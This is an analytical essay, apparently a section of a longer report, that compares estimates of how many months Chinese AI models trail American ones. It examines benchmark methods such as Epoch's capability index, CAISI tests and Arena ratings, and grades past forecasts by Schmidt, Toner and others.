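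Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether acceleration would continue once it began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite evidence that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. They accept that better algorithms might avoid this problem, because each improved system could find further improvements without needing more chips. That could produce a large lead quickly, unless the improvements also became harder to find.

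### Whether a short lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that millions of copies working together could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. A country slightly ahead when this began would soon have far more powerful systems than its rivals. He expected these systems to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

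Aschenbrenner thought America's lead would last only if the country worked to keep it. He thought China could build power plants and data centres quickly, and could steal the important algorithms because American laboratories guarded them badly. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories and build a lead large enough to leave some time for safety.

Later writers also linked fast progress to small leads. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) name *Situational Awareness* and the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* as works that examine how a small initial lead could become decisive. They treat the possibility of a decisive advantage as an open technical question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more modest claim in the essay that Qian discusses. He wants the lead over autocracies to be as large as possible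 so that democracies have room to slow down. His argument assumes that the lead will last through the slowdown, but not that it will grow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need to be far ahead, which they argue is difficult for several reasons. Followers can copy or steal models, and according to the ratings they cite, AI companies' security is well short of what would stop the most capable states. A rival that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

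Part of this disagreement is about speed. A six-month lead amounts to 15 levels if the leader climbs two and a half levels a month, but only three if it climbs one every two months. Aschenbrenner expected something like the faster rate, so he thought months could matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it an open question whether anyone could get so far ahead. They also argue that, however fast AI improves, more intelligent software doesn't produce weapons immediately. Factories and armies take time to build, and a follower could use that time to catch up or attack.

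### Whether shrinking gaps show that leads vanish

Abiri disputes what he calls the Durable Lead Assumption, the belief that a burst of speed gained by dropping safety rules can become a lasting lead. He thinks it is false because AI capabilities spread within months. His main evidence comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called LM Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

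Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 percent can converge even if the follower gains no time on the leader. Suppose a leader scores 73 percent and a follower, six months behind, scores 50. If both improve along a typical S-shaped curve, the leader might score 98 percent 18 months later and the follower 95. The gap has fallen from 23 points to 3, but the follower is still six months behind. Abiri's figures for MMLU and MATH may also reflect real catching up, but they can't measure how much.

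Chatbot Arena has no maximum score, so its figures are better evidence. Percentages are still a poor way to express them, because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. At a rating of about 1,300, a lead of 9.3 percent is about 120 points, so the leader wins roughly 67 percent of the votes. A lead of 1.7 percent is about 22 points, or 53 percent of the votes. So voters did come to find the best Chinese model nearly as good as the leader. But they judge ordinary conversations, and two models can be almost equal at those while one is much better at long research tasks.

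The comparison also ends in February 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 had brought China unusually close. Measuring on a single date can make a gap look smaller or larger than it usually is. For example, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September.

Abiri's evidence shows that followers soon match each American advance, but by then the Americans may have made another. A leader that keeps making advances can stay ahead for years, even if followers match each one within a few months.

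His argument about temporary bursts of speed is stronger than his evidence for it. In the catch-up model, if a leader speeds up and then returns to its old pace, the gap gradually returns to its usual size. With diffusion at 13 percent a month, half of the extra lead is gone in about five months. At that rate, dropping safety rules for a year would enlarge the lead for only a few months after the year ended, unless the faster pace got the leader to AI that permanently sped up its research.

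## How far apart the leading AI developers and countries are

Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in April that Stanford put the American lead at 2.7 percent. Two weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published its tests of a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a newer Chinese model to a six-month-old American one.

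All of these figures can be right, because they come from different tests, use different units and start counting on different days.

Many of the measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. In 2026 this was nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, covers all open-weight models, but its results from July 2024 onward are much the same if only Chinese models are included.

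Epoch AI has published two comparisons of open and closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the general ECI, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version built from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared hacking skills, and The Decoder summarises its results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The newest percentage comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, as reported by Mint.

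| Source | Follower | Date | Scale | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| The Decoder, on CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI's combined score | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI's combined score | about 6 months (4 on cyber) |
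| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | Spring 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| The Decoder, on AISI | Open-weight models | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | After August 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Rogelberg, on Stanford | Best Chinese model | March 2026 | Arena ratings | 2.7 percent |
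| Mint, on Bloomberg | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | LiveBench | 3 percent |

### What a few percent can hide

CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same tests. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
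| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

Both models score close to the maximum in the first two rows, as in the earlier comparisons on MMLU and MATH, so those rows are weak evidence that China has caught up. Each science score also has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference of 1.5 could easily be chance.

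CAISI avoids part of this problem by working with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On its scale, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points better solves 91 percent. If the weaker model solves 91 percent, the better one solves 99 percent. The same difference in ability appears as 41 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second.

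Arena's ratings have no ceiling, but Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent still doesn't show how long the follower would need to gain that much. Rogelberg gives the American lead in March 2026 as 39 rating points, so voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 about 56 percent of the time. If 39 points is 2.7 percent, the American model's rating was roughly 1,480. The top American rating had risen about 180 points in 34 months, from a little over 1,300 in May 2023, or slightly more than 5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is about seven months of progress.

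This conversion is rough because Arena recalculates its ratings as models and voters change, but it suggests that the gap Stanford called "effectively closed" may be about as long as the seven months Epoch measured. The gap has still narrowed since 2023, when the American lead was more than 300 points, enough to win about 85 percent of the votes.

A larger percentage gap in benchmark scores can go with a shorter time lag. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's average of benchmarks. But a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out only about four months earlier.

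Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent gap is harder to convert into months, because the answer depends on how fast the best score was rising. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. That 2.3-point difference is a little over two months if the best score was rising by a point a month, and nearly eight if it was rising by 0.3 points a month. Bloomberg's gap fell from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and then to 3, but it can shrink at a constant lag if the best score rises more slowly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for not using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, which is that each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

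### How Epoch turns many tests into one score

Epoch uses item response theory, a method that statisticians developed for exams in which candidates answer questions of different difficulty. As scaling01 explains, it gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores in its data.

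In early 2026, open and closed models were about 8 points apart in capability on average. Two models with capabilities of 152 and 160 should score 60 and 88 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 (both invented for the example). On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 135 and the same slope, they should score 97 and 99 percent. Under the formula, both pairs of scores reflect the same 8-point gap, but the easier benchmark gives only weak evidence of that gap because the models would differ by just two or three answers on a test of 100 questions.

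A model doesn't need a score on every test, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect the models. This lets Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even though the tests of 2023 are now far too easy. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which works less well for a model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at mathematics. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI had these scores for seven developers in May 2026:

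| Developer | Best model | Released (2026) | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
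| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

Only about four points separated the four American developers, and their ranges overlap so much that their order could easily be wrong. The table also leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users. Including it at scaling01's estimate of 161 would move Anthropic from third to first. The gap between the countries is clearer, since all four American developers scored higher than all three Chinese ones. An American model first passed Kimi K2.6's score in November 2025, so China was about five months behind when Moonshot released K2.6.

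### Which day to count from

The length of a lag depends on which day the count starts, even when everyone agrees on the scores. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, almost the same as GPT-5's 150, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, on 7 August 2025. But the American frontier hardly moved between then and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5.1 was therefore eight months behind if the count starts when an American model first reached its level, but less than five months behind if it starts when the American frontier moved past that level.

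Epoch's rule counts from the last day. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 and got eight months by counting from GPT-5's release. Under Epoch's rule, a model as good as GPT-5 released in late April, when V4 Pro came out, would be only about five months behind. The choice of starting day could therefore explain most of the difference between CAISI's eight months and the four that Edwards and Emberson found for open-weight models.

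The first day is the better starting point for measuring how long a new American capability takes to reach China. If a model could help people build a dangerous weapon, for example, the lag should be counted from when the first such model exists, whether or not the frontier moves in the following months. The last day is better for judging how far the leader has advanced.

Estimates of the gap also depend on when the count ends. CAISI counted up to the release dates of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whereas Epoch's seven-month average includes the months between Chinese releases.

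### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within hours it took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had done before, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was only 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven.

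Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 test vision or using tools to carry out tasks, and none tests cyber skills, long documents or advanced mathematics, as scaling01 points out. The results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding, but weak evidence of its general ability.

scaling01's lag for Kimi K3 is much shorter on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. The row that allows for error combines scaling01's 90 percent range for Kimi K3 (153.9 to 158.2) with the release dates of the American models that Epoch places at either end.

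| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Between the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Between trend lines for the two countries | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Allowing for error in Kimi K3's score | – | about 3–7 months |

The two indices disagree mostly because they cover different skills. Artificial Analysis sets its benchmark weights by hand and gives 58 percent of the total to tool use and fairly short coding tasks, where Kimi K3 was strong. The ECI also includes benchmarks on which Kimi K3 did worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The ECI figure is the better estimate of general ability, but the Artificial Analysis figure may be more useful to a company that wants a coding assistant.

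The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. If scaling01's trend lines continue, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's ECI from the first few results and warned that it would change as more came in, so anyone reusing the figure should check Epoch's current score first.

Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. CAISI and AISI had it and other models attack a simulated company network in increasingly difficult steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed.

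Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth by mid-September, which the Korea Times attributes to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The model had not become worse, and a rank can fall six places in a week if several American companies release models at once. But the fall does show that the July headlines about China catching up were accurate only briefly.

### Tests that developers cannot see

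The largest disagreement in the table of measurements comes from a single source. *How far behind are open models?* covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot look up. For each benchmark, Tveit Ihle and his co-authors choose a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measure the time from when a closed model first reaches each score to when an open-weight model does. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier.

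By spring 2026 the open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap was probably smaller on the public tests because developers had trained these models, perhaps unintentionally, on material that resembled the public questions. If so, the lag on real work could be longer still, because even the private tests contain the kinds of tasks that developers train models to do.

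But there are other possible reasons. People who run private tests often have an outside company host a Chinese model so that its developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured copy can score too low. Two of the private test families may also favour closed models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and running the ARC-AGI tests on closed models sends the questions to those models' developers.

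CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help address the first of these doubts. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on two public benchmarks, so its copy was probably sound. GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The larger gap on PortBench suggests training for the public test, but American models also have uneven strengths. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. One private test therefore isn't enough to determine how much of China's gap comes from training for public tests.

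The ladder method also produces larger gaps than measuring the lag on release day. When a model reaches several new scores at once, the method records a gap for each, including scores that the leading models had reached much earlier. It recorded a ten-month gap for one of Kimi K2.5's results, although the model was less than ten months behind. This affects both public and private tests, so it does not explain why the gap on private tests is nearly twice as long.

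### Restricted models and larger budgets

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the American frontier rose by several points. This immediately widened the gap in points, but the time by which Chinese models lag grows only as months pass without one that matches Mythos Preview.

This matters most for the cyber figures. AISI found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the American models they had matched were released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models stay five months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview about 12 months after its release, even though every measurement until then might show a lag of about five months.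 AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before others get the same tools without safeguards, so defenders would have more time than the July figures suggest.

The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading American models. That estimate depends on leaving out Mythos Preview and similar models and counting from public release dates. scaling01 adds that American developers do more safety testing before release, so the actual gap might be another month longer. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, though less is known about them.

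The amount of computing a tester allows can matter more than the country a model comes from. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, in human working time. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The best models' task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. In the same study, open models were only 5.7 months behind closed ones.

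The gap could be quite different if models were compared at equal cost rather than with equal numbers of tokens. GLM-5.2 ran at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price, according to Hindustan Times, so a user could afford many more attempts. A low price per token doesn't always make the finished task cheap, because some models need more tokens for the same work. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost as well as performance, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. It is also unclear how much Chinese models gain from larger budgets, and their price advantage would matter less if they gained less than GPT-5.3 Codex did.

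### Whether the gap is growing

In May 2026 CAISI reported that the American lead was widening. Its next result suggested that the lead was narrowing, from eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six months over GLM-5.2 in June. Two models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The Decoder noted at the time that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly constant.

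Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models lagged by four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 comparison, but this change is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. Tveit Ihle and his co-authors also found a growing gap, but they measured from January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had narrowed it to its smallest. The cyber lag that AISI measured shrank, and so did Bloomberg's percentage. Whether the gap appears to be growing or shrinking depends on the start date and the test.

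China's lag was clearly shorter in 2026 than in early 2024, when it reached 14 months, but there is no good evidence of a steady trend since the beginning of 2025. Most measurements of general ability put the lag at four to eight months. The lag in coding is near the low end of that range or below it, while the private tests suggest a lag at the high end or somewhat longer.

Ahmed's report in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind doesn't change this estimate, because nine months is a projection of what chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could do. The projection appears to start from Mozilla's estimate of four months, which Tom's Hardware reported in September in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that the measured gap had doubled in two months.

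## How forecasts of the American lead in AI have fared

Epoch AI's index, which goes back to the start of 2023, provides a check on claims made since then about how far China trails the American frontier. On that index, the lag stayed between four and 14 months from 2023 through the end of 2025. Many well-known claims fall above or below that range.

### China about to overtake

The first statements came before anyone measured the lag in this way. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that America's lead would continue "over the next five years". After that, he expected China to catch up "extremely quickly", according to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) covers the same speech, but its headline suggests that China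 was already winning.

Schmidt's five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, with the United States still clearly ahead. His forecast was much better than the headline. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that the conventional wisdom by then was that China was close to leading the world in AI. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who studied Chinese AI, told Vanian that this was exaggerated. Ding was right about the following years. He later estimated, in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that Chinese laboratories needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020.

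### China years behind

In June 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao went further in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article meant to show that the United States could regulate AI without losing to China. They wrote that China trailed by "years, not months", after Chinese researchers told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

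They had good reasons to doubt the hype about Chinese models. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-3, but it reached that size by combining several models. Baidu had used prerecorded examples to launch its rival to ChatGPT. Of the Chinese models they had studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese chips. A draft rule would also have required developers to verify that their training data was true, though Beijing softened this requirement in the final rules that July.

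China was nevertheless closer behind than they thought. The first Chinese model to beat GPT-4's score on the ECI came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 and 11 months after the article. That date could be wrong, because GPT-4's score has a range from 118.6 to 130.4. But the range for DeepSeek's R1, which came out 22 months after GPT-4, starts at 136.9, so China almost certainly needed less than two years to beat GPT-4's score.

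Toner, Xiao and Ding cited the missile gap as a reason not to overrate a rival. They were right that China was not about to surge ahead, but they underrated it. They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. Nobody has been able to test that, because the leaders haven't slowed down for long enough. They acknowledged that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", but gave no probability or date.

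Chinese business leaders said much the same. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, told a podcast that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). The best Chinese model was still weaker than GPT-4, which was then almost 13 months old, so Tsai was too pessimistic by perhaps ten months. He also said that Chinese companies had enough chips in stock to keep training language models for another year or 18 months. The 18 months ended in October 2025, shortly after Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model yet. Chinese companies kept training models afterwards, partly on smuggled and rented chips, but Tsai hadn't said that they would stop.

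Tsai and the researchers who spoke to Toner, Xiao and Ding underestimated their own side, though people often overestimate theirs. Tsai had a reason to stress the damage from American export controls, which had hurt Alibaba's cloud business. The researchers may have been pessimistic because they saw their own failures up close.

### Schmidt changes his mind

Schmidt's views are the easiest to follow through this period because he kept giving estimates. After a visit to China in 2023, he told TIME that the country was two to three years behind. He repeated the figure to Bloomberg in 2024, called it "an eternity", and said he expected the lead to continue for a while, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

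That November he reversed himself. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he told a Harvard audience the United States was falling behind China. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him telling Bloomberg around the same time that new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had "caught up or they're very close behind". In PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), broadcast in December, he said he had been wrong about the two years and that China "will catch up".

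| Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | November 2017 | American lead lasts five more years, then China catches up very quickly | The lead lasted; "catches up" is too vague to grade |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | China "years, not months" behind in language models | At most 14 months |
| Schmidt | 2023 | China two to three years behind | At most 14 months |
| Tsai | April 2024 | China "possibly two years behind" | About 13 to 14 months |
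| Schmidt | 2024, before November | America two or three years ahead, and for a while yet | At most 14 months, but America still led at the end of 2025 |
| Schmidt, as the Crimson reported him | November 2024 | America behind China | America ahead by at least four months |
| Schmidt | Late 2024 | China level or very close behind | At least four months behind |

The outcomes from 2023 on use Epoch's lag. A speaker might instead have meant that China would need two or three years to reach the American level of the day. That would also have been wrong, because the best American models of spring 2024 were weaker than R1, which came out less than a year later.

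Schmidt's old estimate was too long by at least ten months, and his new one was too short by at least four. The new estimate was closer in months, but the old one had the right country in front and, by the Crimson's account, the new one did not. A forecaster who cares mainly about who leads would therefore have done better with the old estimate.

His advice also stayed the same. He warned that China would catch up "if we stop running" when he thought it was years behind, and he wanted American companies to innovate as quickly as possible when he thought it had nearly caught up. If a speaker would recommend the same policy whatever the lag, the recommendation is not evidence of how large the lag is.

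Anyone grading such claims should check the speaker's own words. Tsai said "possibly two years", but *Chinese Firms Lag Behind U.S. Peers in AI ‘By Two Years’* (Sun, 2024) reported his view as "at least two years". The Crimson's summary of Schmidt's view is also stronger than the sentences it quotes from him. He said that the Chinese "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off", which is not quite a claim that they were ahead.

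### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1-preview but kept most of the method secret. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could reproduce a major American advance in about four months. DeepSeek also published its method and let anyone download the model.

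On the ECI, R1 scored 139.3 and China was still about four months behind, but many people concluded that China had drawn level. Stanford's AI Index offers some support for their view. According to Business Today, it reports that R1 "briefly matched" the best American model in February 2025, a comparison that rests on Arena votes.

American developers soon moved further ahead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 in February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 146.8 in April. Within three months of R1's release, the best American model scored more than seven points above it.

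Chinese developers then closed part of this gap and stalled. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released four leading models that scored between 144.6 and 145.3 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. At the end of the year, the best Chinese score was still below one that an American model had reached more than eight months earlier. Someone who heard in January 2025 that China had caught up, and expected it to stay level, would have been further off at the end of the year than at the start.

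Test scores may also have overstated the Chinese models' abilities. The blogger gleech suggests that the models may do worse on tasks they haven't seen, and notes that an earlier Chinese model, Yi, did worse on new questions. This is consistent with their longer lags on private tests, although it is hard to tell how much of the difference it explains.

### What the $6 million left out

R1 became famous partly for its price. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, a news report, repeats the claim that DeepSeek made it in two months for less than $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price:

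2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

Some researchers doubted the number, but it is plausible for what it covers. Epoch estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which developers commonly achieve. With DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, the training would have taken about 57 days, which also agrees with the company's account.

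However, the figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of buying the chips, which would have come to tens of millions of dollars. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the main objection within weeks, telling Bloomberg that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost" (Fortune, 2025).

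Hassabis also said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". He runs a competitor, so his claim needs checking, if only roughly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. If the cost of matching a given model falls 3.2 times a year, as it did for GPT-3, a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $13 million by the time V3 came out, 21 months later. DeepSeek reported spending less than half of that on a better model. It was therefore ahead of the trend, but by much less than a comparison of $6 million with $100 million suggests. Its advantage was smaller still if Altman's figure covers more than a final training run.

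SAN also writes that China spent 23 times less money than the United States to reach nearly the same quality. That number probably comes from Stanford's comparison of private investment in AI, which includes money for start-ups, products and data centres, so it doesn't measure what a model costs to develop. Stanford cautions that the comparison understates Chinese spending because so much of that spending comes through the state.

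### From months to weeks

Opinion moved again in July 2026. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and that the lead shrank to months with R1. After new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, he writes, it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

This was roughly true on the Artificial Analysis index. But on the ECI, Kimi K3 was more than four months behind, about as far as R1 had been 18 months earlier. On general ability, the claim that China was level with the United States or only weeks behind has therefore been wrong each time, though less wrong than the claim that it was two or three years behind.

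The excitement over Kimi K3 also led several people to guess its ECI before Epoch had enough results to score the model. These guesses, which scaling01 recorded, can be checked against Epoch's score.

| Forecaster | Guess for Kimi K3's ECI |
|---|---|
| scaling01's readers | 158–159 |
| Teortaxes, another commentator | 157–158 |
| scaling01 | 156–157 |
| Conversion from the Artificial Analysis index | 158.3 (80 percent range 154.5–162.0) |
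| **Preliminary score** | **155.5** |

Every guess was too high. The readers missed by about three points, or about two and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Only the statistical conversion gave a range with a stated probability, and the result fell within that range. One model isn't enough to show that people generally overrate Chinese releases in their first week, but anyone could repeat the exercise with the next release.

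scaling01 also suspected that Kimi K3 looked so strong because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back better models, and wrote that nobody would be talking about China catching up if they had released them. Kimi K3's fall to ninth place after both companies brought out new flagships in September agrees with this, though other companies released models too.

### Forecasts definite enough to score

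The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains some of the most specific numbers. It put a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, about six months behind the leading American developer in mid-2026, and gave China about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Both numbers have held up well. Most measurements from the spring and summer of 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind, and China has about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022.

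AI 2027 was less accurate in assuming that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have pooled nearly half of the country's AI chips for DeepCent. The real DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's computing power, or about a tenth of China's. The scenario's forecast of China's lag was still right, perhaps because Chinese developers got more out of scattered chips than expected, or because pooling chips wouldn't have made much difference so soon.

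The forecast was also easy to get right, because China was already several months behind when the scenario came out. Someone who assumed that nothing would change would have done about as well. The harder predictions are still to come. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal an American model in early 2027, and the lag shrinks to about two months by that autumn.

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace on the quantities it could measure. This is weak evidence about the lead, since both countries can fall behind a timetable together. The group's estimate of the lead in August 2026 was still centered on the earlier figure of six months.

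Forecasters give probabilities less often than they give lags. SAN reports that Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told CNN that the chance of China overtaking the United States within three to five years was below 20 percent, and that even 20 was "very optimistic". A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent would score 0.04 if China did not overtake the United States and 0.64 if it did. But Lin didn't define overtaking, which has already happened by Stanford's account but never on the ECI.

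scaling01's forecasts are easier to check because they name an index, a score and a date. Extending each company's own trend, scaling01 expected Moonshot AI to reach 161 on the ECI around 23 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from early November to late February. For Z.AI the central date was 31 December and the interval ran from late October to late April.

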